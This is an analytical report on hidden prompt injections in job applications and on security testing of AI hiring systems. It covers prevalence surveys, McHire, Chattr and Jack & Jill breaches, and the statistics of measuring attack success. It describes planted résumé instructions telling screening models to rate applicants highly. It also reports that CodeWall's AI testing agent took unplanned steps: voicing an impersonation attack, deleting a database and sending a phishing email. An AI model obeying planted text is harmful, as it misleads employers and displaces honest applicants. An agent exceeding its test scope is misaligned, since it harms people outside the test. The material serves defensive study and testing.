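Staffing firms and software vendors have given their own figures, mostly in remarks to reporters. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, seems to be the earliest source for two of them. ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, said it detects hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Greenhouse, which sells an applicant tracking system, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick.

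Days later, ManpowerGroup's Max Leaming said in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) that the 10% figure applied only to résumés scanned by a new system called Sophie. He put the share among all résumés at a "single digit percentage".

The highest figure comes from a survey in Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), in which 41% of 1,200 US job seekers admitted to using prompt injections and 52% of the rest said they were considering it. *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters* (Paoli, 2025) gives figures by sector from the same survey: 65% in IT and 54% in banking or finance.

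| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with hidden text that looks deliberate | 1.0%, or about 0.9% without false alarms |
| The Star, quoting Greenhouse | Résumés that contain a "trick" | 1% |
| Dodds, quoting ManpowerGroup | Résumés with hidden text, in one new system | About 10% |
| Greenhouse | US job seekers who say they have used hidden text | 41% |
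| Greenhouse | US hiring managers who say they have caught it | 22% |

The two 1% figures are less comparable than they seem. According to Dodds, Greenhouse counts "resume hacks" in general, which include AI prompts, while the hireEZ study counts only text that a reader can't see. Neither Greenhouse nor ManpowerGroup has given reporters a false-alarm rate.

ManpowerGroup's 10% may include harmless text. The rules in the hireEZ study marked about 2% of résumés as suspicious, and the language model then classified a large share of those as accidental. A firm that counts all hidden text will get a higher figure than one that counts only apparent manipulation, but on this evidence it would not be five or ten times as high. The new system may also handle unusual vacancies or applicants. Leaming also suggests that outside recruiters and résumé-sending services may add the text, since some of them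 earn money when a client gets a job.

#### What 41% of job seekers may have meant

The survey measures the share of people and the other figures measure the share of résumés, so 41% and 1% could both be right in principle. If everyone sent the same number of applications, each person who used hidden text would have to use it in only about one application in 41. That is unlikely, because people tend to reuse the same résumé.

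The wording probably explains more of the gap. Greenhouse's announcement describes prompt injections as "hidden text designed to bypass AI filters" but doesn't include the question. The job site Monster found that 40% of job seekers add keywords from the job description to their résumé most of the time, and another 36% sometimes do. These keywords can be in plain view, but someone who adds them to get past a filter might well say yes to a question about bypassing filters. Others may have thought the question was about the prompts they type into ChatGPT when they write a résumé.

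Hiring managers' answers fit the lower figures better. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who has examined 25 closely enough to notice it has a 22% chance of having seen at least one case (1 − 0.99²⁵ = 0.22). If 41% contained it, nearly every such manager would have seen it. Most managers read more than 25 résumés, but they rarely check for invisible words. The 41% is best read as evidence that many job seekers are willing to try to get round a filter.

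### Success stories

A recent graduate said in The Star that she sent her ordinary résumé to about 60 employers and got one interview. She then added hidden prompts written by ChatGPT, applied to about 30 more, and got six interviews and a job as a behavioural technician. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, got five invitations within days of uploading a résumé with an added line of praise. The Ohio Employer Law Blog describes a Reddit user who got an interview in less than 24 hours, but says nobody knows whether the hidden text was the reason.

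The graduate's case looks the strongest because her results can be compared before and after she added the hidden text. If the text had no effect and nothing else changed, the chance that at least six of her seven interviews would come from her last 30 applications is about one in 200. But other things may have changed, such as the season or the jobs she applied for. Reporters also don't pick applicants at random. If a thousand people with similar records tried hidden text that did nothing, about five would see an improvement this large by luck, and they would have more reason to post about it than people whose results stayed the same.

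Razak has no such comparison, and at least one recruiter rejected him after finding the prompt. Tom Oliver, who copied the idea from TikTok, didn't get the job either. His recruiter had turned all the text in the résumé black and read the hidden line.

The Reddit user's text is identical to an example that Zhang and colleagues took from real résumés. Applicants seem to copy the same lines from each other, so employers can easily recognise those lines once somebody has found them.

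Some recruiters and vendors say the trick no longer works. Leaming told Dodds that the odds had been fair two years earlier but were now "incredibly slim". Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, could not think of any legitimate applicant tracking system on which it would work. He argued that applicants would need to know the employer's criteria to write an effective prompt, and that if they knew the criteria, they could write a better résumé instead. Julia Toothacre, a career strategist, said many recruiters rely more on knock-out questions, which hidden text doesn't affect.

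These are opinions too, and Leaming's employer has an interest in deterring applicants from using hidden prompts. The Star reports that some prompts still get past ManpowerGroup's checks and that the company discovers them only afterwards. One applicant had hidden more than 120 lines of code in a photograph's data. In controlled experiments, some models followed planted text much of the time and others hardly ever did, so the tactic may work with some employers and never with others.

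The only figure for the older keyword trick is also poorly supported. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Job seekers are using tricks like the 'white font' hack*, repeats another ManpowerGroup executive's claim that hidden keywords might explain "10% or 15% of the variability" between accepted and rejected résumés. Taken literally, that would mean a correlation of 0.32 to 0.39, a large effect for one line of white text. The executive gave no data, and he may only have meant that the trick helps a little.

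### Deceit, or a response to opaque screening

Natalie Park, a recruiter in North Carolina, says in The Star that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidate because she wants people who present themselves honestly. This objection is stronger for some jobs. People Matters, citing a Business Insider report, describes an application for a legal and compliance job that contained about 1,500 characters of white text instructing the software to rate the applicant as highly qualified whatever her credentials. An employer can reasonably take that as evidence of how she would do the job.

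Applicants who defend the practice usually point to employers' own use of software. Razak thinks that if recruitment agencies may use AI to screen him, he may use it in return. Oliver assumed that no person would look at his résumé unless he got past the screening software. Deepali Vyas, a recruiting executive quoted by Black Enterprise, argues that if an employer's hiring process can't tell a great candidate from a well-prompted one, the process is at fault.

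Recruiters' answers support part of this complaint. In Greenhouse's survey, only 21% of US recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people, and 8% had no idea what their algorithms prioritised. Among job seekers, 87% thought it important for employers to be open about their use of AI. In a survey of 1,001 US job seekers reported by HR Dive, 77% worried that software would filter out their résumé before anyone read it.

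Applicants and employers also make the situation worse for each other. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Paoli about an "AI doom loop" in which applicants use AI to send more applications and employers use more AI to reject them. Paddy Lambros, who runs a company that makes an AI career agent, said that people who expect nobody to read their application have little reason to write it carefully.

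Opaque screening explains why people hide text, but it is a weak justification. Hidden text doesn't make the screening more transparent, and if it works, it usually takes an interview from another applicant who faced the same screening. Employers could remove much of the excuse by saying what their software looks for and letting rejected applicants ask for a human review.

Hidden text also doesn't necessarily justify rejecting an applicant. Leaming declines to call the practice malicious, partly because someone else may have added the text. Louis Taylor, the recruiter who found Oliver's hidden line, phoned him about it, and Oliver apologized and laughed. Taylor says some managers see such a line as clever and others as deceitful.

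### Outside tests of working products

None of these stories includes a controlled comparison, in which the same candidate goes through the same product twice with only one detail changed. Outsiders have run such tests on commercial hiring software, but the best-known ones predate language-model screening and did not involve hidden text.

In 2021, reporters at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, published *Objective or Biased*, a test of video-interview software from the Munich company Retorio. The software estimated personality traits from a short video. An actress gave the same answers in several videos while varying her appearance. Her scores changed when she wore glasses or a headscarf, and when a bookshelf appeared in the background. An applicant could therefore have changed her scores by changing her background, without knowing anything about the model.

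In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predicted personality from written material. They checked whether each product gave the same person the same score when nothing relevant had changed, not whether personality predicts success at work. A test that fails this check can't be valid, although one that passes may still measure the wrong thing.

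Both products failed. Crystal often returned different scores for the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI gave different scores for a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile. It also kept linking records, often incorrectly.

The result for Crystal matters for any later test of hidden text. If the file format alone can change a score, a tester who adds a line of white text and also saves the résumé in a new format can't tell which change affected the score. The tester needs to save the original and altered résumés with the same program and in the same format, and to submit the original more than once to see how much its score varies without any changes.

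These findings describe the products as they were in 2021 and 2022, and scoring personality is a different task from matching a résumé to a job. There seems to be no published test of today's résumé screeners in which outside researchers plant text in applications to a deployed product and record who gets through. The experiments with language models used screeners the researchers set up themselves, while the studies at hireEZ and Indeed used real résumés but had no data on hiring outcomes.

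An outsider who wanted to fill this gap with invented applicants would need a lot of them. Suppose 5% of ordinary résumés lead to an interview and the tester wants to detect a rise to 10%. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of applications in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

or about 860 in total. Recruiters would spend time on people who don't exist, and some of those people might take interview places from real applicants. A vendor or employer that agreed to the test could avoid both problems by running it on a separate copy of the system. The tester would then see the scores directly and could manage with far fewer résumés.

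## What penetration tests of hiring systems cover and have found

Vendors and employers that agree to an outside test usually order a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission. Companies rarely publish the results. Most public knowledge about the security of hiring software comes from outsiders who tested it uninvited. The serious faults they found were in logins, access checks and databases, not in screening models.

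### From scope to retest

A penetration test starts with a written scope, which lists the systems the testers may attack, the methods they may use, the dates, and someone to call if a system fails. Each system's owner has to give permission. An employer that rents an applicant tracking system can let testers into its own account, but it can't authorise an attack on the vendor's servers, which also hold data on other employers' applicants. The scope also specifies what access the testers get. Without an account they see little more than the login page and the application form, so a useful test of a hiring system needs at least an applicant's account and a recruiter's.

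The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards agency NIST, divides penetration testing into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During discovery, the testers list the pages, APIs and upload forms and look for known faults in the software behind them. They then try to exploit what they found. A tester logged in as a recruiter might change the application number in a request to see whether the server returns another employer's applicant. If it does, she stops, because one record is enough to prove the fault. A successful attack often reveals more of the system, so the testers return to discovery.

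The testers' report describes each fault, how to reproduce it, how serious it is and how to repair it. After the repairs, the testers repeat the same attacks. This retest shows whether the repairs worked, but not whether the developers introduced a new fault while making them.

A red-team exercise, in the older security sense, starts with an adversary and a goal, such as getting an unqualified applicant hired, and lets the team choose its route. The team might plant text in a résumé, steal a recruiter's password or telephone the helpdesk. The term is used much more loosely in AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on generative models and 104 research papers and found no agreed definition. Testing lasted six or seven months before release in two of the exercises, while crowd workers in others spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. The short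 exercises concentrated on attacks that worked quickly, so harder ones may have gone untried. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold its model.

An employer therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim to have red-teamed its screening model. Feffer and colleagues propose questions to ask, including which version the team tested, which threat it considered, whether its resources matched a real attacker's, and who is responsible for the repairs. For a hiring product, a useful answer would be that the team tested the current version with the same access as an applicant who can send one PDF and never sees a score.

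A test can target the model alone or the whole hiring system, of which the model is only one part. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current practice for concentrating on technical flaws in models. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the aim of red teaming as imitating real attacks on whole systems.

### Four parts of a hiring system

Vendors seldom publish the scope of their penetration tests, so the comparison below describes an ordinary web application test, not a survey of the tests vendors have ordered.

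| Part | What a conventional test examines | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and API | Weak passwords, login limits, access to other users' records | Staff logins and forgotten test accounts that the scope leaves out |
| File handling and parser | Malware, oversized or disguised files, documents that run code on the server | Text that the parser extracts and a reader can't see |
| Model behaviour | Often nothing; sometimes whether a chatbot reveals its instructions or private data | Whether planted text changes a score or a ranking |
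| Workflow | Skipped steps and users who act beyond their role | Whether recruiters check the scores, and whether anyone would notice a wrong rejection |

Access checks are hard to test automatically. A scanning program can request a job application and receive it without detecting that it was submitted to a different company. Gentle (2026) also writes in *Protect Recruitment Platforms with Automated Web Application Security Testing*, a promotional article, that a platform can pass a routine scan and still show one candidate's résumé to another. To find such faults, a tester needs accounts at two employers and has to try to open each employer's records from the other's account.

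A résumé with a hidden list of skills passes the usual file checks because it is a valid PDF and contains no malicious code. To test for this attack, the tester has to compare the extracted text with the visible page, then submit the résumé with and without the hidden list. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported in July 2026 that the same algorithm on a recruitment platform can score identical résumés differently, so the tester also has to repeat each submission.

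Model behaviour and workflow overlap when staff can give the model instructions. A conventional tester would check whether an ordinary recruiter can press the button that waives a requirement, but might not check whether the recruiter can get the same waiver by asking the language model. Such requests often worked in the experiments by Roy and colleagues.

### McHire and the password 123456

In the best-known test of a hiring system, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours in mid-2025 on McHire, a recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. They started with a job application. Applicants there chat with Olivia, a bot made by the hiring-software company Paradox.ai. Carroll and Curry describe the test in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh.

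They answered Olivia's questions and took a personality test, and their application then seemed to be waiting for human review. They tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the bot could give only prepared replies. They then found the login page for restaurant owners, which had a small link for Paradox.ai's staff. They entered 123456 as both the username and the password and became administrators of a test restaurant. This access alone exposed no applicants, since the restaurant's only employees were Paradox.ai staff.

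The more serious fault was behind the login. Carroll and Curry applied for a job at the test restaurant and saw that the request that fetched their application identified the applicant by a number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the server returned the details of a real McDonald's applicant. The server evidently accepted any suitable login without checking whether the applicant had applied to that user's restaurant. Security specialists call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. The records included names, addresses, telephone numbers, form answers and a token that would let someone else log in as the applicant.

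The researchers reported both faults at 5:46 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June. McDonald's replied within 40 minutes, the password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed the repairs the next evening. The researchers had struggled to find someone to tell because Paradox.ai published no security contact. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), the company took responsibility, added a contact address and announced a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting faults.

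#### How many people the fault exposed

The figure of 64 million applicants seems to come from the record number, and it is probably too high. According to Paradox.ai, the records were chats, not job applications, and most were not linked to a candidate and held no candidate's personal information. If the numbering started at one and skipped no numbers, fewer than about 32 million records contained such information. The number of people would be lower still if some applied more than once.

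The researchers downloaded only seven records, five of which contained personal details. Communications of the ACM reports that McDonald's cited those five as evidence that the effect was limited. But the number was small because the researchers stopped early. Anyone could have retrieved the rest by continuing down the record numbers.

Paradox.ai also said it was confident from its records that no other outsider had used the test account. But according to the researchers, anyone with a McHire login and access to an inbox could have exploited the fault, so a restaurant manager would not have needed the test account's weak password. In its statement, Paradox.ai did not mention checking other accounts for misuse.

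#### What the earlier tests and audits missed

Paradox.ai admitted that none of its penetration tests had "previously identified the issue". The company may have meant the password, the IDOR or both. Krebs on Security (2025) interprets the admission as covering the test account and describes the tests as annual. Nobody had logged in to the account since 2019, so several rounds of testing probably missed it.

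Testers routinely try passwords as simple as 123456, so they more likely missed these flaws because the scope was narrow than because the attack was difficult. The staff login may have been out of scope, or the testers may have had an account at only one restaurant and no other to compare it with. Paradox.ai has not published the scopes, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

The company's security audits may have missed the account, but this is less clear because the account could have been created after they ended. In February 2019, Paradox.ai announced that it had completed audits for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II, in which an auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Neither is a penetration test. Paradox.ai told Krebs on Security that its contractors did not have to meet its internal security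 standards at the time, which may explain the password.

The same article describes a weakness that a penetration test restricted to the website would not have found, though a red team allowed to attack staff and contractors might have. In June 2025, malware on a Paradox.ai developer's personal device stole hundreds of passwords. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai said that few of the stolen passwords still worked.

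The case is a reason for employers not to spend their whole security budget on the model. Carroll and Curry's prompt injection achieved nothing, but guessing a password and changing a number was enough to cause the largest known exposure of applicants' data from a hiring chatbot.

### Tests of other hiring vendors

In January 2024, an even simpler fault gave outsiders control of the database behind Chattr, a hiring chatbot for fast-food chains. MrBruh's *How I pwned half of America's fast food chains, simultaneously* describes searching the websites of AI start-ups for connection details to Firebase, Google's database service. These details are public because a visitor's browser needs them, and rules in the database decide what each user may read or change. The details alone gave MrBruh no access to Chattr's data, but once he used Firebase to register as a new user, he could read and change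 everything.

The database held applicants' details, private messages and some passwords in plain text. MrBruh, then a 19-year-old student in New Zealand, reported the fault on 9 January, three days after finding it, and Chattr repaired it the next day. The company wrote on LinkedIn that its engineers had acted swiftly, according to KQED's *AI software vulnerable to attacks by both professional and amateur hackers*. MrBruh blamed competition, saying it leads companies to take shortcuts.

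According to 404 Media's *Hackers Break into AI Hiring Chatbot*, the researchers could seemingly accept or reject individual applicants. An intruder with that access doesn't need prompt injection, because he can change the model's decision after it is made. A test of the model alone would not find this weakness.

#### Four small faults at Jack & Jill

CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, tested the London recruitment start-up Jack & Jill in early 2026. The tester was an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out its own steps. CodeWall's *AI vs AI* describes how the agent combined four faults, none of them critical alone:

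- A tool for analysing job adverts would fetch almost any web address, including the platform's internal pages. The agent used it to get a description of the API and the login settings.
- The settings showed that a test mode was still on. It let anyone log in under certain invented email addresses with a fixed code, without receiving any email.
- The platform assigned users to companies by the part of the email address after the @ sign. The agent could therefore claim to belong to a company without proving it.
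- The last step gave administrator rights to any logged-in user, even one who had come in through the candidates' login.

The agent joined CodeWall's own account on the platform as an administrator, which let it read the company's contract and edit its job adverts. CodeWall rated the combination 9.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale and said it would have worked against any customer.

The published evidence covers only CodeWall's own account, but its chief executive, Paul Price, told Sowash in *Hacking Jack & Jill*, a recruiting podcast, that the faults gave access to other organisations' recruitment data. They very probably could have, but showing it would have meant opening those organisations' files. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* presents the findings as the company's claims. Price described the test as partly marketing, though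 he also said Jack & Jill read a draft and asked for only minor changes.

The agent then attacked Jack, the AI model that interviews candidates, by speaking to it in a generated voice over 28 rounds. Jack refused to reveal its instructions or any private data, even when the agent claimed to be Donald Trump and the platform's new owner, but it did greet an invented journalist as an old acquaintance. The model resisted the attacks better than the software around it, since the voice service had let the agent connect without logging in.

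These cases do not show that models are the safest part of a hiring system. Olivia may not have been able to write free-form replies, and CodeWall's agent tried to extract secrets from Jack, not to get an unqualified candidate recommended. Outsiders also have a reason to look for database faults first, because they can prove one with a single stranger's record, while showing that a score was manipulated takes repeated trials.

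### A case study of the model alone

In the case study *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth hid instructions in a supermarket cashier's CV and tested only the model, not the accounts, the workflow or the hiring product. The standard and reasoning versions of Qwen3 30B each had three runs, one with clean CVs, one with the short instruction and one with the longer instruction. The paper reports no repeats of these six runs.

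Both versions recommended the cashier in all four runs with planted text. The longer instruction was to present his poor degree grade as a virtue. The standard version left the grade out of its letter, while the reasoning version included it in the letter that revealed the manipulation. Wirth suggests that absurd instructions overload a reasoning model and make it reveal the manipulation. With only one letter from each version, the difference could just as well be chance, and he proposes a follow-up with more than 100 CVs.

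Six runs can't show how often a hidden instruction would succeed, or whether it would work in a product an employer can buy. The conditions also favoured the attacker. In the published transcripts, the hiring instructions are in the user's message, under a generic system message, and nothing warns the model about text in the CVs. All three candidates' CVs were in the same prompt, and the model had to choose one candidate.

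The comparison between the two versions also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning. Wirth says that they differ only in whether they reason before answering, but he later allows that the slip may come from how the model learned to separate its thoughts from its answer. He adds that only about 3 billion of the model's parameters are active at a time, which may make it a poor guide to larger models. A vendor could still use the design to test its own product by submitting a clearly unqualified CV with and without planted text.

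### What guidance and law require

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. One of its examples is a résumé with planted text split into several pieces, which together lead a model to recommend the candidate. OWASP advises regular penetration tests that treat the model as an untrusted user. For a hiring system, this means assuming that the model will sometimes follow an applicant's instructions and checking that the surrounding software limits the damage, for example by preventing the model from changing the answer to a knock-out question. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) adds test procedures for the application, model, infrastructure and data.

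NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a taxonomy that defines attacks and defences but sets no test or pass mark. It classifies text planted in a résumé as indirect prompt injection, because the text reaches the model through a document instead of a user's request. It classifies model extraction as a privacy attack. An employer can use these terms to ask a vendor exactly what its last test covered. Following NIST's guidance is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

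The EU's AI Act, which is binding, lists software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which seems to include planted text. Article 15 does not mention penetration tests.

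Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, against measures and thresholds set in advance, to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements. A provider would find it hard to show that a system resists attack without trying some attacks, but it may choose the method and use its own staff. Providers of hiring software may also assess their own compliance without an outside body. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. That testing covers the model, not the hiring product a vendor builds on it.

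None of these high-risk duties applies to hiring software yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already comes closer to requiring a security test. Article 32 requires companies, where appropriate, to have a process for regularly testing whether their security works. A penetration test is an obvious way to comply, and it should look for faults like McHire's, which expose personal data. Article 32 less clearly requires anyone to test whether a hidden list of skills raises a score.

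### Testing live systems without harming applicants

A test on a live hiring system can affect people who never agreed to it. Carroll and Curry had to view strangers' records to confirm the McHire fault. At Chattr, a careless test of write access could have changed a real applicant's result. A tester can reduce the risk by changing only records she created.

Automated testers need tighter limits because they may take steps that nobody planned. Price did not instruct CodeWall's agent to speak to Jack and did not know it could produce a voice. During its development, the agent deleted a database on one internal test target and sent a phishing email in another case, according to *Jack & Jill went up the hill* (2026), a CIO.com article. Price said CodeWall has since added safeguards. On a recruitment platform, a similar email could reach applicants who are waiting to hear about a job.

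Testing a separate copy of the system avoids most of this harm, but the copy may not include old accounts like the one at McHire. The employer or vendor can run the model and parser tests on the copy, then allow a short test of the live system's logins and access checks using accounts created for the purpose.

Outsiders also face contractual and legal risks. A vendor's terms may forbid false profiles, automated access or attempts to copy the model, and an employer that breaks those terms could lose its account. Some companies publish a disclosure policy setting out what outsiders may test. Price did not contact Jack & Jill beforehand. When his interviewers asked about this, he said that many companies have such policies, and he accepted their description of an "unofficial invite". Other companies' policies don't give permission to test a particular company, and a policy on reporting faults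 doesn't necessarily authorise taking over accounts.

In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking. The policy does not stop companies from suing. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies on hiring sites to look for discrimination. A federal court in Washington, D.C. found that breaking a website's terms would not in itself be a crime under the Act. The ruling helps testers who submit invented résumés much more than those who log in with a guessed password.

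Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, and as passed it had no exception for research. A vendor can remove much of the legal uncertainty by naming the systems that outsiders may test, allowing up to a set number of invented applicants, and promising not to sue researchers who follow the rules.

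## What a test result proves and what it leaves open

One successful request was enough to prove the fault in McHire, because the same request would have returned a stranger's record every time. One success against a language model proves less, because the model may grade the same résumé differently on a second run. If a tester plants a line in a résumé and the résumé passes, the tester still has to show that it passed because of the line.

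A few repeats are usually enough. Suppose the altered résumé passes in all five of its runs and the original fails in all five. If the line had no effect, the five passes were equally likely to fall on any five of the ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten, so the chance of this split is 1 in 252. With three runs of each version, the chance would be 1 in 20.

A tester whose attack succeeds has proved that a weakness exists in the version she tested, with that prompt, parser and file type. She has not measured how often attacks work, since she may have tried two hundred lines of text before one succeeded, or picked a résumé that was already just below the cutoff.

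*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, but the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. Even in an exercise this large, reporting only whether each model was ever hijacked would hide that difference.

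### When every attack fails

Suppose an attack works with probability p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

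| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A vendor that reports 300 failed attacks has not ruled out a success rate of 1%. At that rate, if 5,000 applicants used such an attack, about 50 would get through.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated runs of one résumé are not. Roy and colleagues ran each résumé 20 times at temperature zero, the setting that allows the least random variation. Such runs show whether an answer is stable, but they add little information about other résumés. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per résumé and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. If a tester runs 10 résumés 30 times each and ρ is 0.5, the 300 attempts count as about 19 independent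 ones, which raises the upper limit from 1% to 14%.

Statisticians also disagree about whether to rely on the upper limit at all. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommend using whatever else is known about the event. Suppose product A withstood all 30 attacks in its test, while 20 of 1,000 attacks succeeded against product B. The upper limits are 9.5% for A and 2.9% for B, so an employer who compares limits would buy B, although A may well be safer and was tested with fewer attacks. Knowing how similar products performed would help. But a vendor can lower the estimate by using optimistic assumptions, without running any attacks, so its report should also give the raw counts.

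#### An attacker who does not pick at random

The upper limit applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Suppose 1% of all possible attack texts always work on a product and the rest never do. A tester who draws 300 texts at random has about a 5% chance of missing every one that works, but an applicant who copies a working text from a forum succeeds every time.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Its staff tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on office tasks that the model carried out through other software. The strongest attack from an existing collection worked 11% of the time, while the strongest attack the testers developed for this model worked 81% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when they tailored attacks to 12 published defences.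 Their attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported rates near zero.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker. In another of CAISI's tests, the average success rate over five harmful tasks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The rate rose no higher than 80% because attacks on some tasks failed almost every time, which could not be seen from the 57% average. An applicant gets one attempt per vacancy, but she may apply to 25 employers that use the same product.

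Most applicants can't tailor an attack to a system they never see, so an 81% rate would overstate the threat from them. It is a better estimate of how often attacks sold by a coaching service could work if the service had access to a customer account.

### The résumés that neither detector flagged

In their study of hireEZ's résumés, Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the 61,151 files that neither detector had flagged, found no hidden injections, and took this as a sign that misses are rare. But finding none in 100 files only limits the share with injections to 2.95% at 95% confidence. Up to about 1,800 of the unflagged files could therefore contain injections, compared with the estimated 724 real cases that the two detectors found together.

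Because the unflagged files far outnumber the real attacks, a miss rate of 3% among them could mean that the detectors missed more attacks than they found. At that upper limit, about 2,500 of the 62,029 résumés would contain hidden text, or 4.1% instead of 1.2%, and the detectors would have caught only 29% of them. The sample is also compatible with no misses.

To show that the detectors missed fewer than 72 cases, a tenth of the number they found, the researchers would have to check about 2,500 unflagged files and find no missed cases. They say checking an unflagged file takes more work than reviewing a flagged one, because the reviewer has to compare the whole extracted text with the page. At ten minutes a file, the check would take over 400 hours.

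### A controlled test of one screening product

To measure the effect of planted text, a tester needs three versions of each résumé: one unchanged, one with the attack text, and one with neutral text of the same length, in the same place and format. If the attack text is an instruction, the neutral text can be a remark about the weather. For a hidden list of skills, a better control is a list from an unrelated occupation, such as pastry terms in an accountant's résumé. The tester saves all three files with the same program and submits them in random order, so that a product update during the test doesn't affect one version more than another.

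Suppose she takes eight résumés for each of five jobs and submits every version ten times, which makes 1,200 submissions. She might get these results:

| Version | Share of runs that pass |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% |
| Neutral text | 26% |
| Attack text | 44% |

The content of the attack accounts for 18 percentage points. Without the neutral version, she would have reported 24.

She should treat the 40 résumés, not the runs, as her sample. For each résumé, she subtracts the pass rate with neutral text from the pass rate with attack text, then averages the 40 differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 40 points, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. If she treated the 400 runs of each version as independent, she would get a margin of 6.5 points, about half what it should be.

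The tester needs to include several jobs because a product may weight the same kind of evidence very differently. In tests by Roy and colleagues, removing evidence of SQL lowered the back-end engineer's score from GPT-OSS-120B by about 20 points, while removing evidence of automated testing, which the job also required, lowered it by about 4. A false claim could therefore gain an applicant about 20 points or about 4, depending on the skill she invents. The tester should also include applicants whom recruiters would clearly reject, since people often disagree about the rest.

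A tester who writes her own attack texts has to develop them on different résumés from those in the final test. Otherwise she will pick texts that happen to suit those résumés, and the measured success rate will be too high. CAISI separated its tasks this way, and the attacks it developed for one simulated workplace also worked in three others.

#### One injector and many

For a product that ranks applicants against each other, the tester needs a whole pool of résumés. She could take 100 résumés and a shortlist of ten, and plant text in one résumé, then in ten, then in fifty. Baxi and colleagues recommend testing with several attackers because testing with only one can give a badly wrong estimate of how vulnerable a system is. They tried every combination of attackers among ten résumés, or 252 combinations per round for five attackers, and cut the number of rounds from 100 to 30 to keep the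 cost down. Ten attackers among 100 résumés give about 17 trillion combinations, so the tester has to draw some at random.

The tester should record who enters the shortlist and who drops out when the attack is added, and should also rank the unaltered applications several times. If two of the ten shortlisted people change from run to run without an attack, one displaced applicant in the attack run is not evidence of manipulation.

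Test results should also include failed outputs, because planted text may cause a model to return a broken answer, and an employer's software must still handle the applicants in that batch. Baxi and colleagues discarded any answer that was not a complete ranking, which is reasonable in a study of rankings.

### How many résumés are enough

A penetration test, like a test with invented applicants, needs a large sample to detect a small effect. Telling a pass rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 résumés in each of two independent groups. With only 100 in each group, the tester would expect five passes in one and ten in the other, but chance could easily produce that gap, so she would miss a real doubling of the pass rate almost three times in four. Telling 5% from 40% takes only about 20 résumés in each group.

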